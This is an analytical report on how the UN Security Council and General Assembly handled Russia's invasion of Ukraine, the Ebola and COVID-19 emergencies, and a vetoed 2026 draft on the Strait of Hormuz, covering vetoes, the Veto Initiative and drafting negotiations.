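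2. Nine Council members, in a procedural vote, or a majority of all UN members request an emergency special session of the Assembly.
3. If the Assembly is not already in session, it can meet within 24 hours.
4. The Assembly recommends collective measures by a two-thirds majority of those voting. If there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, these can include armed force.
5. Each government decides whether to follow the recommendation.

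The last step reflects the Charter, which lets the Assembly only discuss matters of peace and security and make recommendations about them. The International Court of Justice has treated coercive action as the one area reserved to the Council. Many lawyers also hold that a recommendation cannot make an unlawful use of force lawful. On this view, the Assembly can urge states to help defend a victim of aggression, which Article 51 already allows. The Assembly has recommended force under the procedure only once, in February 1951, when it called on states to assist the UN action in Korea. According to Security Council Report, scholars still disagree about whether this added anything to the Council's earlier resolutions.

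The day after the veto, the United States and Albania finalized a draft resolution referring the matter to an emergency special session of the General Assembly. The Council adopted it as resolution 2623 on Sunday, 27 February. All fifteen members voted as they had on Friday, eleven to one with three abstentions, but this time Russia's vote could not block the result. The Council had last called such a session in 1982, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Calls Emergency Special Session of General Assembly on Ukraine Crisis* (2022).

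The Assembly met the next day. On 2 March it voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore Russia's aggression "in the strongest terms" and demand a complete withdrawal. Only Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria voted with Russia against it. The text did not recommend sanctions, arms deliveries or any other collective measure, so the Assembly did not use the main power the procedure gives it. A stronger text would have won fewer votes. In the debate on resolution 2623, Brazil's ambassador had already asked members to be "exceedingly cautious" and warned that sanctions could make matters worse.

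The Assembly could have acted without a referral, since it now meets throughout the year. It did so without one after Russia's veto on Crimea in 2014, voting 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to affirm Ukraine's territorial integrity. That vote came twelve days after the veto, compared with five days in 2022. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) suggests that several members chose the formal referral mainly to send a political signal.

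The session has remained open and has produced some practical results. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended an international register of the damage Russia had caused, and six months later the Council of Europe, a regional human rights organization, set one up in The Hague. The register records claims but cannot make Russia pay them.

### The first week outside the UN

Governments opposed to the invasion imposed sanctions without waiting for the Council. On 21 February, within hours of Putin recognizing the two regions, the United States banned trade with them and new investment there. Britain and the European Union followed over the next two days, so the British ambassador could point to sanctions on Russian banks and oligarchs at the Council meeting of 23 February. The EU announced much broader sanctions on 24 February. The United States announced measures against Putin and his foreign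 minister, Sergey Lavrov, on 25 February, the day of the veto.

On 26 February, day 2, the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the European Commission announced they would stop Russia's central bank from using its foreign reserves. The measures took effect on day 4 and immobilized about $300 billion, nearly half of the reserves, even though Russia had built them up partly to withstand sanctions. The governments could act this fast because most of the money was in their own financial systems.

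Britain flew about 2,000 anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in January, before the war began. On 26 February Germany dropped its long-standing refusal to send weapons into a war and promised anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles. The next day the EU agreed to finance arms deliveries for the first time. That afternoon the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Council that $350 million in security assistance was on its way.

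The International Criminal Court also acted within the week. On 28 February its prosecutor, Karim Khan, said he would seek the judges' permission to investigate. By 2 March, 39 of the court's member states had referred the situation to him, which made permission unnecessary, and he opened the investigation that day. The court did not need the Council, as it had for Syria, because Ukraine, though not yet a member, had accepted its jurisdiction in 2014 and 2015. In March 2023 the judges issued a warrant for Putin's arrest over the deportation of Ukrainian children.

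Much of this speed came from preparation. American officials had been warning their allies of an invasion since November 2021, and governments had spent the winter drawing up sanctions. The threat of sanctions did not deter Putin, and imposing them did not end the war. The weapons helped Ukraine hold Kyiv, and Russian forces withdrew from the area around the city within six weeks of invading.

### What the Council could have added

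The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait, and these governments froze Russia's reserves just as quickly without a Council decision. Such a decision would have obliged every UN member to apply the sanctions. As it was, China, India, Turkey and most countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America imposed none, and China and India became the main buyers of oil that Russia could no longer sell in Europe.

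Council sanctions would also have settled some legal doubts. A central bank's assets are normally immune in foreign countries, and lawyers disagree about how far states not under attack themselves may override that immunity in response to aggression. A binding resolution under Chapter VII would have given those states clear authority for the freeze.

The gap in criminal law is harder to fill. The International Criminal Court can try Russians for war crimes in Ukraine, but not for the crime of aggression, because Russia has not joined the court. It could try that crime only if the Council referred the case. In June 2025, more than three years into the war, Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to create a special tribunal for aggression instead.

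Authorization to use force would have mattered less. Article 51 allowed any country to send troops to defend Ukraine from the first day, without a Council vote. None openly sent an army in 2022, mainly because of the risk of war with a nuclear power.

The Council would probably have failed to impose sanctions even if Russia had been barred from voting. China also has a veto. The draft resolution of 25 February contained no sanctions, and China abstained only after the sponsors had removed the reference to Chapter VII.

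### A debate after every veto

Russia's veto revived an idea that Liechtenstein and other states had been developing since before the COVID-19 pandemic. On 26 April 2022 the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262, known as the Veto Initiative, without a vote. It requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency special session on the same situation. The Assembly invites the Council to submit a report at least 72 hours before the debate. The member that cast the veto may speak first but does not have to explain its veto. All the members that cast vetoes spoke in the debates held up to the end of 2025.

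France, Britain and the United States were among the 83 co-sponsors. France and Britain gave up little by co-sponsoring, since neither uses its veto any more. The United States knew that the Assembly already debated most US vetoes, which usually concern Israel.

The Assembly held thirteen of these debates by the end of 2025, on subjects including North Korea, Syria, Mali, Gaza, Sudan and weapons in space. It held two more in 2026, on 16 April after a veto on the Strait of Hormuz and on 1 October after a veto on Iran sanctions. On 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft that would have supported Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). Under the initiative, a debate on that veto was due by mid-November.

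There is little evidence that the debates deter vetoes. Permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. The United States, which had co-sponsored the initiative, cast three vetoes that year and two in 2025. Some governments may have held back a veto to avoid a debate, but no record would show this. At one debate, Denmark suggested that pressure from the elected members had helped to rescue the aid operation in Syria after Russia's veto of July 2022. But the Council had agreed to continue the operation on 12 July, nine days before the debate.

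The initiative was mainly meant to make permanent members answer for their votes in public, and it does. It is of little use in an emergency, because the debate can come up to ten working days after a veto and need not lead to a decision. In October 2026 the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that the initiative "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). A proposed standing group would prepare an Assembly resolution after each veto. This might lead more debates to end in decisions, but Security Council Report warns that it could add bureaucracy to work that interested states already do among themselves.

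### Resolution 2774

For three years, the Council as a body said very little about the war. On 6 May 2022, 71 days after the invasion began, it agreed on a short presidential statement that supported Guterres's efforts to find a peaceful solution but avoided the words "war" and "invasion". It adopted its first substantive resolution on the full-scale war on 24 February 2025, the third anniversary of the invasion.

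The change came from Washington, where Donald Trump had returned to the presidency in January 2025 and wanted a quick settlement. The United States wrote a short text that mourned the loss of life, implored a swift end to the conflict and urged a lasting peace. The text did not name Russia as the aggressor, call for its withdrawal or mention Ukraine's territorial integrity.

The Council's five European members, Britain, Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia, proposed three amendments. Two of them, one affirming Ukraine's sovereignty within its recognized borders and the other calling for a just peace in line with the Charter, won enough votes to pass, but Russia vetoed both. The third European amendment and two proposed by Russia fell short of nine votes. France also tried to postpone the vote because members had not really negotiated the text, but that attempt failed, according to the United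 Nations' *With 10 Votes in Favour, 5 Abstentions, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2774* (2025).

The Council then adopted the unamended text by ten votes to none, with the five Europeans abstaining. China, Russia and the United States voted in favor, along with seven elected members. One of the seven was Panama, whose ambassador said of the text that "its silence speaks more eloquently than its words". France or Britain could have blocked the resolution with a veto, and any two of the seven elected supporters could have blocked it by abstaining.

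Earlier that day the United States had put the same text to the General Assembly, where the Europeans amended it to mention Russia's "full-scale invasion" and Ukraine's territorial integrity. The amended version passed with 93 votes, and the United States abstained on its own resolution. A year later the Assembly called for an immediate ceasefire by 107 votes to 12, with 51 abstentions. The United States abstained again, after asking for paragraphs on territorial integrity and the Charter to be removed, according to Adnkronos' *Ukraine, UN General Assembly calls for immediate ceasefire and lasting peace* (2026).

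Resolution 2774 had little effect on the war. It was the Council's only formal decision or agreed statement on Ukraine in 2025, and Security Council Report expected the deadlock to continue in 2026 unless the two sides made peace. According to the United Nations' *10110th Meeting (PM)*, Russia's representative said at a meeting on the fourth anniversary that the war would continue "for as long as necessary". The Council met again on 9 November 2026 to discuss Russian strikes on Ukraine's power grid. UN News reported that American-backed talks were about to begin in Abu Dhabi.

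### The case for the veto

The best defence of the veto is that it keeps the UN from going to war with a nuclear power. If eleven votes had been enough to order action against Russia in February 2022, governments would have had to choose between fighting the country with the world's largest nuclear arsenal and abandoning their own order. Putin put his nuclear forces on alert on 27 February, the day the Council referred the war to the Assembly.

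The veto also gives the great powers a reason to stay in the organization. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland. Finland still lost territory three months later, and the League had one fewer great power. Russia remained in the UN, and in July 2022 the UN and Turkey brokered an agreement with Russia that let Ukraine export grain across the Black Sea for a year.

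Russia's ambassador, Nebenzia, by contrast, told the Council that the veto is a mechanism for keeping balance in the world, not a privilege, and Russian diplomats say that it obliges members to look for a compromise. The veto can lead to compromise when a permanent member is protecting an ally, as in the agreement on Syria's chemical weapons, but it works badly when that member is the attacker. In three years, Russia accepted only one resolution on the substance of the war, and that resolution did not say who had started it.

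The nuclear argument is much stronger, but it justifies a narrower veto than the one in the Charter. The draft of 25 February authorized no force and imposed no sanctions, so adopting it would not have committed anyone to fight Russia. The risk of nuclear war also does not explain why Russia should be able to stop aid convoys to Syria, or why the United States should be able to block a call for a ceasefire in Gaza. Several states argued at San Francisco in 1945 that the veto should not extend to the peaceful settlement of disputes, but the major powers refused, leaving only the duty to abstain.

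Critics can also point out that nuclear weapons deter with or without a veto, since Western governments had a legal right to fight for Ukraine and chose not to. But each government made that choice for itself and could do so quietly. If the Council had ordered Russia to withdraw and authorized states to enforce the order, they would have found it harder to stay out of the war, and Russia might have expected them to fight. This is a good reason to keep a veto over force, and perhaps over the most severe sanctions.

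Many governments object to the veto on principle, because it gives five states a legal privilege over the other 188 and preserves the ranking of powers from 1945. Some want to abolish it. Others would accept restraint, through pledges like those that followed the Syrian vetoes or stricter application of the duty to abstain. If the veto had applied only to Chapter VII measures in 2022, Russia could still have blocked sanctions and the use of force. It would have lost only the power to block a rebuke from the Council, and the General Assembly issued its own five days later anyway.

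## Ebola and COVID-19: the Council and global health emergencies

Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020 spread across borders without military action, so no permanent member had an invasion or an ally to defend. The Council unanimously adopted a resolution on each disease. The Ebola resolution came 41 days after the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declared an international emergency, and the COVID-19 resolution came 153 days after the WHO's declaration for that disease.

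| | Ebola, 2014 | COVID-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| WHO declares an emergency | 8 August | 30 January |
| Members start work on a draft resolution | 15 September | Late March |
| The Council meets on the epidemic as a whole | 18 September | 9 April |
| The Council adopts a resolution | 18 September (day 41) | 1 July (day 153) |

### How WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds all WHO members, let the organization's director-general declare a "public health emergency of international concern" on the advice of a committee of experts, without a vote by governments. Affected countries present their evidence but have no veto. In August 2014 the committee met by teleconference over two days, heard from Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria, and advised that Ebola was an "extraordinary event" that put other states at risk, according to WHO (2014).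 The director-general, Margaret Chan, declared the emergency on 8 August.

The declaration still came very late, 139 days after laboratories confirmed Ebola in Guinea on 22 March. On 20 June, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had called the epidemic "totally out of control". The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts appointed by WHO, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. *Learning from Ebola Virus* also blames the three worst-hit governments, which feared travel and trade restrictions and sent WHO misleadingly low case numbers for months.

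Their fear was reasonable, because nearly a quarter of WHO's members later imposed travel bans and other measures that WHO had not called for. This breached the regulations, but WHO could not punish them. The panel suggested insurance payments for countries that report an outbreak. It also proposed an intermediate level of alert, since the director-general could only declare a full emergency or none at all.

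WHO moved much faster on COVID-19, declaring an emergency about a month after it learned of the first cases in Wuhan, China. The declaration procedure is a useful model because one official can act on expert advice before governments agree. But it depends on governments reporting honestly and on the official being willing to offend them.

### Ebola: three days from draft to vote

The Council heard about Ebola on 8 July 2014, at a meeting on West Africa, and expressed "deep concern" in a press statement the next day. Most members still saw the outbreak as a health problem rather than a threat to security, according to Security Council Report's *October 2014 Monthly Forecast* (2014).

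Events in Liberia changed this, partly because the UN had peacekeepers there. On 16 August protesters overran an isolation center in Monrovia, the capital, and 17 patients escaped. The government then quarantined West Point, a slum of about 70,000 people, and a boy died in clashes between residents and security forces. Some countries with troops in the UN mission spoke of withdrawing them. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had just recommended that the mission keep shrinking but reversed this advice within two weeks. On 15 September the Council halted the reduction for three months.

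Samantha Power, the American ambassador and Council president that month, had meanwhile proposed an emergency meeting on the whole epidemic. The United States circulated a draft late on 15 September, and the Council adopted it as resolution 2177 on the afternoon of 18 September. It had a record number of co-sponsors, 130 according to Power's announcement and 134 according to a later count by Security Council Report.

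The permanent members had little to argue about over Ebola, although Russia had vetoed drafts on Crimea and Syria earlier that year. The presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had asked for a UN resolution on 29 August, so nobody could object that the Council was overriding their sovereignty. The draft blamed no government and imposed no obligations. *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines in the current global health regime* argues that governments also realized the disease could easily spread beyond Africa.

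Russia had doubts about calling an epidemic a threat to international peace and security. According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Meeting and Resolution on Ebola Crisis* (2014), the United States addressed them by amending the text so that it attributed the threat to the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak "in Africa". This made it harder to cite the resolution as a precedent for epidemics in general.

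### What resolution 2177 added

When the Council voted, WHO had reports of more than 5,500 infections and more than 2,500 deaths. Reported infections had roughly tripled since WHO declared the emergency. Chan told the meeting that the reported numbers were vast underestimates. Cases were doubling every three weeks, and the UN's Ebola coordinator, David Nabarro, estimated that the response had to become 20 times larger to get ahead of the disease, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). The estimated cost of controlling the epidemic had roughly doubled in 19 days, from $490 million to $1 billion.

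Resolution 2177 was the first in which the Council found that an epidemic was a threat to international peace and security. This finding allowed the Council to impose measures under Chapter VII, but it only asked states to send field hospitals, medical staff and aircraft, and to lift the travel restrictions that were isolating the three countries. The resolution used the word "decides" only to keep the subject on the Council's agenda.

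Much of the help was already on its way. WHO had published a plan on 28 August. The African Union had authorized a medical mission, Cuba had promised 165 doctors and nurses, and Britain 700 treatment beds. The United States had announced that it would set up 17 treatment centers and deploy 3,000 troops.

The meeting may have brought in more aid. Power had asked governments to come with specific pledges, and many of the 45 or so speakers after the vote made them. Honigsbaum (2017), in *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, thinks the debate at the UN had a "galvanising effect", and notes that the US Congress approved $5.4 billion for Ebola by the end of the year. But President Barack Obama had pledged the troops, the largest single contribution, before the Council met, so the resolution cannot have prompted that pledge, and it may have had little to do with the money either.

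Ban also announced the UN's first emergency health mission at the meeting, the United Nations Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER). The General Assembly, not the Council, welcomed his plan the next day, and the mission was established immediately but took longer to get working. The United Nations (2016) interviewed 175 people for a review of the mission and found that UNMEER had helped UN agencies to raise money but struggled to recruit specialists. At first it borrowed staff and vehicles from the peacekeepers in Liberia. Its headquarters were in Ghana, which simplified flights and supplies but cut it off from the people doing the work.

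The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel advised against creating another mission like UNMEER, which closed on 31 July 2015. The panel's chair, Barbara Stocking, said it was difficult to set up a new system in the middle of a crisis, according to CIDRAP's *WHO independent panel calls out Ebola response flaws*. The epidemic eventually reached 28,638 reported cases and 11,316 deaths, which was below the worst forecasts. About four-fifths of the cases came after the Council's vote.

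### COVID-19: a quarrel over names

Estonia, then an elected member, proposed a press statement on COVID-19 on 18 March 2020. China and South Africa questioned whether the pandemic was a matter of international peace and security. Around the same time, President Emmanuel Macron of France tried to get the five permanent members to agree on a resolution. The talks stalled because the United States wanted the text to link the virus explicitly to China. It first demanded that the text use the name "Wuhan virus", according to International Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020).

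On 23 March Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for an immediate ceasefire in every war, so that aid could reach people and health workers could fight the disease. Ceasefires were clearly within the Council's remit. France worked on a draft resolution with the permanent members, and Tunisia worked on another with the elected members. The Council held its first meeting on the pandemic, by video, on 9 April. Around that time France persuaded China and the United States to call the disease COVID-19. France also added an exception for counter-terrorism operations, which Russia and the United States wanted. The elected members disagreed about whether to ask for sanctions to be eased during the pandemic.

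On 14 April President Donald Trump suspended American funding for WHO, pending a review of how it had handled the pandemic. The United States then refused any mention of WHO in the resolution, while China insisted on one. China could point out that the Council had named WHO in its resolutions on AIDS and Ebola, but it also saw a chance to embarrass the United States for abandoning the agency. American diplomats offered to drop all their other requests, including a call for "transparency" aimed at China, if the text left WHO out.

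According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020), France and Tunisia replaced the World Health Organization's name with a reference to "specialized health agencies" in early May. They believed the United States would agree and placed the draft under a silence procedure on 7 May. American and Chinese diplomats in New York had been ready to accept the wording, but Washington overruled its diplomats and broke silence by objecting to the draft.

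Some members wanted to put the draft to a vote to find out whether China or the United States would veto a global ceasefire, but France and Tunisia preferred not to. A dispute over a phrase therefore blocked the draft without a formal veto. Nobody opposed the ceasefire, but no government cared enough about it to force a vote, and one diplomat told International Crisis Group that the whole process was "trivial".

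In June the two sponsors agreed that the Council would not name WHO but would say it had "considered" General Assembly resolution 74/270, which acknowledges WHO's crucial role. The Assembly had adopted that resolution on 2 April, before Trump suspended the funding, so this compromise had been available throughout the quarrel. The draft went in blue, the final form before a vote, on 28 June. Members voted in writing because they were still meeting by video, and the Council announced the adoption of resolution 2532 on 1 July, 100 days after Guterres's appeal. Confirmed cases worldwide had risen from fewer than 8,000 when WHO declared the emergency to more than ten million when the Council acted.

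In 2014 nobody argued about where Ebola came from, and every permanent member accepted WHO as the lead agency despite its mistakes. In 2020 China would not accept a text that blamed it for COVID-19, and the United States would not endorse WHO, which it had just stopped funding. Although both countries faced the same disease, they disagreed about who was responsible and who should lead the response. Similar disputes could stall a US–Chinese channel for AI incidents.

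### What happened to the ceasefires

Guterres's appeal had some early success. He said armed groups in almost a dozen countries had responded positively by early April. By June, 171 states had endorsed the appeal. But many of the truces were short. Communist rebels in the Philippines resumed fighting after 26 days. The National Liberation Army (ELN), a guerrilla group in Colombia, declared a one-month ceasefire and did not renew it. When the Council finally acted, Guterres said the positive results "have since expired, in some cases broken down", according to Rome Reports' *UN Security Council's COVID-19 resolution* (2020).

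Resolution 2532 demanded an immediate end to fighting in all the conflicts on the Council's agenda and called on warring parties everywhere to pause for at least 90 days. It threatened no penalties. A month later International Crisis Group judged its practical effects "all but nil". Only the ELN had cited the resolution when it offered to stop fighting, and the Colombian government turned the offer down. Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war on 27 September, before the 90 days were over.

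The fullest count, *Pandemic Pauses* (Wise, Badanjak and colleagues, 2021), recorded 25 ceasefires in 17 countries in the year from March 2020, but only 12 of the declarations mentioned COVID-19. Six were agreements between opposing sides. The others were one-sided promises, and several of the groups that made them reserved the right to shoot back. Some of the ceasefires would probably have happened anyway. The Taliban declared theirs for the Eid holidays, as they had in 2018, and one in eastern Ukraine came out of existing talks.

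Wise and colleagues found that the resolution briefly revived interest in the appeal but led to few further ceasefires. They could not say whether 2020 had more ceasefires than a normal year, because nobody had counted earlier ones in the same way. The appeal may therefore have had some effect, but there is little evidence that the resolution contributed much, since most of the activity came in the spring, before the Council adopted it.

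An earlier resolution might have done slightly better, because in April there were still truces to prolong. International Crisis Group argued that month that quick support from the Council could encourage groups that had stopped fighting to maintain their truces. By August it conceded that there were strong reasons to doubt this. Armed groups had their own motives for a truce, including a wish for publicity and recognition, and these could fade whatever the Council did.

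### The wrong forum?

Others besides China and South Africa wondered whether the Council should deal with a pandemic at all. Tunisia's first ideas for a resolution included training medical staff and developing a vaccine. Most members thought this went too far, and one European official warned the Council not to "bite off more than it can chew".

Sanctions and force do not work on a virus. In Liberia the Council at least had peacekeepers who could help with transport and supplies, but COVID-19 struck early in countries such as Italy and Iran, where the UN had little or no presence. Taking COVID-19 to the Council also gave China and the United States another place to fight about it, where each had a veto. The General Assembly called for global cooperation 90 days before the Council did. The Assembly's resolution was not binding, but the Council's had no penalties behind it and changed little.

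The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel took the opposite view in 2015, that health should be at the center of the global security agenda, and asked for set procedures for bringing health crises to the Council. This has some merit, because governments had ignored WHO's travel advice during the Ebola epidemic and only the Council could have turned that advice into an enforceable order. But in 2014 the Council only "called on" governments to lift their restrictions, and Russia had hesitated even to describe the epidemic as a threat.

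The critics are largely right about COVID-19, but their case is weaker when an epidemic breaks out in a war zone. During a later Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which the Council followed through 2019 and 2020, UN peacekeepers worked with health experts to get aid into dangerous areas, providing protection that WHO could not have provided itself.

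## The Strait of Hormuz, 2026: seventeen days of drafting and a veto

The COVID-19 resolution of 2020 gave no government new powers, but in March 2026 Bahrain, an elected member, asked the Council to authorize force to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the strait, which lies between Iran and Oman. Over the next 17 days Bahrain revised its draft six times and finally removed the authorization. China and Russia vetoed the final draft.

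| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 0 | The United States and Israel attack Iran; the Council meets |
| 6 March | 6 | Bahrain circulates a draft condemning Iran's attacks on its neighbors |
| 11 March | 11 | The Council adopts it as resolution 2817 (13–0–2) |
| 21 March | 21 | Bahrain circulates a draft authorizing force in the strait |
| 2 April | 33 | Bahrain puts a weaker version in blue, then postpones the vote |
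| 7 April | 38 | China and Russia veto a version without authorization (11–2–2) |
| 7 May | 68 | Bahrain and the United States present another draft |

### Five days to a condemnation

The first American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated the same day against Israel and American bases in neighboring countries. France asked for an emergency Council meeting that morning, with Colombia's support. Bahrain, which hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, asked separately for a briefing on the Iranian attacks, according to Security Council Report's *Emergency Meeting on the Military Escalation in the Middle East* (2026). The Council met at four that afternoon.

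The United States told the other members that it wanted to destroy Iran's nuclear and missile programs, which it called threats to international peace. Iran replied that it was the victim and was acting in self-defence under Article 51. Most members avoided condemning the United States and Israel outright (PassBlue, *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran*, 2026). The United States could have vetoed any resolution against its own attack.

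Iran soon widened its response. It struck airports, hotels and homes in more than ten countries, attacked merchant ships and reportedly laid mines in the strait. Traffic through the strait fell by more than 90 percent, according to the UN (2026).

Bahrain circulated its first draft on 6 March, on behalf of Jordan and the six Gulf monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). Security Council Report's *The Middle East Crisis* (2026) describes a very short negotiation. Bahrain held one round of talks, on 9 March, at which China and Russia called the text unbalanced. Bahrain then softened a few phrases and put the draft under a silence procedure, which gave members until the next morning to object. China and Russia objected, and Bahrain put the draft in blue, ready for a vote, without changing it again. The Council adopted it on 11 March by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining.

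Resolution 2817 condemned Iran's "egregious attacks" on seven neighboring countries, found that they were a serious threat to international peace and security, and demanded that they stop. It also condemned any attempt to close the strait. It did not authorize any state to enforce these demands, which largely explains why it passed quickly. Members could support it without deciding who would fight Iran, where or for how long.

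Bahrain also needed China and Russia only to abstain. A veto would have set them against the Gulf states, which were under attack and had asked for help, and against the 136 governments that co-sponsored the text. The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026) reported the view that this level of support partly explained why neither country vetoed it.

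Critics objected that the resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, had said on 6 March that more than 1,300 people had been killed in Iran. Iranian health officials said that a strike on an elementary school in Minab had killed at least 175 people, many of them children. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, condemned attacks on civilians but said the text left out the root cause of the conflict, according to Global Issues' *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails* (2026).

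The criticism was accurate, and Bahrain had heard it before the vote. But adding criticism of the strikes would have risked an American veto. Russia offered a way around this with a rival draft that named no country and urged all parties to stop fighting. It received only four votes, from China, Pakistan, Russia and Somalia. Latvia and the United States voted against it, and nine members abstained. Pakistan and Somalia voted for both texts.

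### From "all necessary means" to encouragement

Iran did not comply with resolution 2817, and ten days later Bahrain returned to the Council to ask it to authorize force. Its first draft invoked Chapter VII and would have let states use "all necessary means" to keep the strait open, either alone or in voluntary naval coalitions. It also threatened sanctions against anyone who obstructed shipping. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) traces the draft through the following two weeks.

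| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| First draft, 21 March | Authorizes "all necessary means" under Chapter VII, in and around the strait, with no end date |
| Third revision | Drops the reference to Chapter VII but keeps the authorization |
| Fourth revision | Limits the area to the strait and adjacent waters, for at least six months |
| Compromise with France, early April | Authorizes only "all defensive means necessary" |
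| Sixth revision, 6 April | Authorizes nothing; "strongly encourages" states to coordinate defensive efforts |

China and Russia opposed the whole idea and urged Bahrain to drop it. They argued that states could read the draft as permission for almost any use of force against Iran, and that it ignored how the war had started. Bahrain responded by deleting the words "Chapter VII", a small concession because the draft still declared Iran's actions a threat to international peace and still authorized force. China and Russia saw this and kept objecting. They broke the silence procedure twice during the talks.

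Several other members accepted the aim but wanted a narrower authorization. Britain asked for clearer wording and raised the lack of a time limit. The first draft's authorization would have lasted until the Council decided otherwise, so ending it would have taken a new resolution, which the United States could have vetoed. The authorization for aid to Syria, by contrast, expired regularly, so Russia could end it by vetoing its renewal. Bahrain's fourth revision set the period at "at least six months", which gave a minimum but no clear end. The Council's three African members, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Somalia, asked that any action show due regard for the safety of shipping.

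France was the most important critic among the countries that wanted the strait open. It argued that states should use force only defensively, and in March it showed a few members its own draft. The Council held closed consultations on 1 April at France's request. France, supported by Greece, objected to Bahrain's text under the silence procedure. Bahrain then accepted the French phrase "all defensive means necessary". This wording would have let a warship fire on boats attacking a tanker but not bomb the bases they came from.

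Bahrain put a draft in blue on 2 April and planned a vote for the next day, but postponed it. The stated reason was that 3 April was Good Friday, a UN holiday. The Washington Examiner's *UN Security Council delays vote on escorting ships through Strait of Hormuz* pointed out that everyone knew about the holiday when Bahrain chose the date. Security Council Report attributes the delay to continuing disagreement.

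Over the weekend Bahrain gave up on authorization. It used parts of the French draft to write a text encouraging interested states to coordinate defensive efforts, including escorts for merchant ships. The new version covered only the strait, not the adjacent waters. It called for a return to diplomacy and replaced the threat of sanctions with a readiness to "consider further measures". It also stated that the resolution would not create customary international law, so that nobody could cite it as a precedent for other straits. The sixth revision went in blue on 6 April.

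### The vote

The Council voted the next morning. Eleven members supported the draft, including France, Britain and the United States. Colombia and Pakistan abstained, and China and Russia voted against, as the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) records.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, complained that the text presented Iran as the only source of tension and did not mention the American and Israeli attacks. China and Russia also said that states could still use the paragraph on escorts to justify force. Iran's ambassador said the draft would "punish the victim" and give the attackers legal cover, according to UN News' *Security Council*.

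On 21 March it was reasonable to fear that the resolution would give legal cover for attacks on Iran. The first draft would have authorized any willing state to use force against Iran in the strait, including the United States, which had started the war. Russia had voiced the same fear over Syria, after the bombing of Libya. By 7 April the argument was much weaker, because the final draft offered little legal cover to a government that wanted to attack Iran. It called for states to coordinate defensively and reaffirmed the right they already claimed to protect their ships.

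Iran's selective blockade may also have influenced the vote. By then Iran was letting through a limited number of ships linked to countries it considered friendly, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, as Al-Monitor's *China, Russia veto scaled-back Hormuz resolution at UN Security Council* (2026) reported. China and Russia vetoed the draft, and Pakistan abstained. Pakistan had another motive, since it was mediating between Iran and the United States. China still had good reason to want the strait fully open, because it buys much of its oil from the Gulf.

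Bahrain's concessions won over France but not China and Russia, the two members it most needed to persuade. In February 2022, China had abstained on the Ukraine draft after its sponsors removed the reference to Chapter VII. In 2026, Bahrain removed far more from its draft, but China still opposed it. One-sidedness alone cannot explain the veto, because China and Russia had let resolution 2817 pass even though it also did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. The vetoed draft asked states to send warships, and China and Russia did not want the Council to endorse that while the war continued.

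The draft was in effect deadlocked from an early stage. If Bahrain had put its first version to a vote in March, China and Russia would probably have vetoed that too, and Bahrain might have struggled to get nine votes because so many members objected to the draft's scope. Most of the 17 days therefore went into seeking abstentions that China and Russia may never have intended to give.

### The deadline that evening

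President Donald Trump had threatened to bomb Iran's power plants and bridges if it did not open the strait by 8 p.m. on 7 April. The Council had scheduled its vote for 11 a.m. that day. That morning Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if there was no deal. He had postponed earlier deadlines for Iran.

Trump did not carry out the threat. The United States and Iran agreed that night to a ceasefire mediated by Pakistan. The two governments decided within a day whether to escalate or stop, after the Council had spent over two weeks discussing how warships might protect tankers.

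The final draft would probably not have changed this. Lederer and Amiri (2026), in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*, doubted that adoption would have affected the war, because Bahrain had weakened the text so much. Iran had already ignored a Council demand to stop attacking ships. The draft's only new requirement was for the UN Secretary-General to report on Iranian attacks within a week and then every 30 days.

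The original draft would have carried more legal weight, but it too lacked navies willing to enforce it. The United States was using its ships in the region against Iran without the Council's permission. Trump had called for a multinational naval coalition, but Australia, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Japan, Spain and Britain responded cautiously, and some said openly that they would not help to force the strait open. France was exploring an international mission that would start after the heaviest fighting had ended. On 2 April Britain hosted talks among 40 countries about forming a coalition. These governments needed safer conditions as much as legal authority. A UN mandate might have helped some of them justify sending ships later, but it would not have removed mines or stopped missiles in the first week of April.

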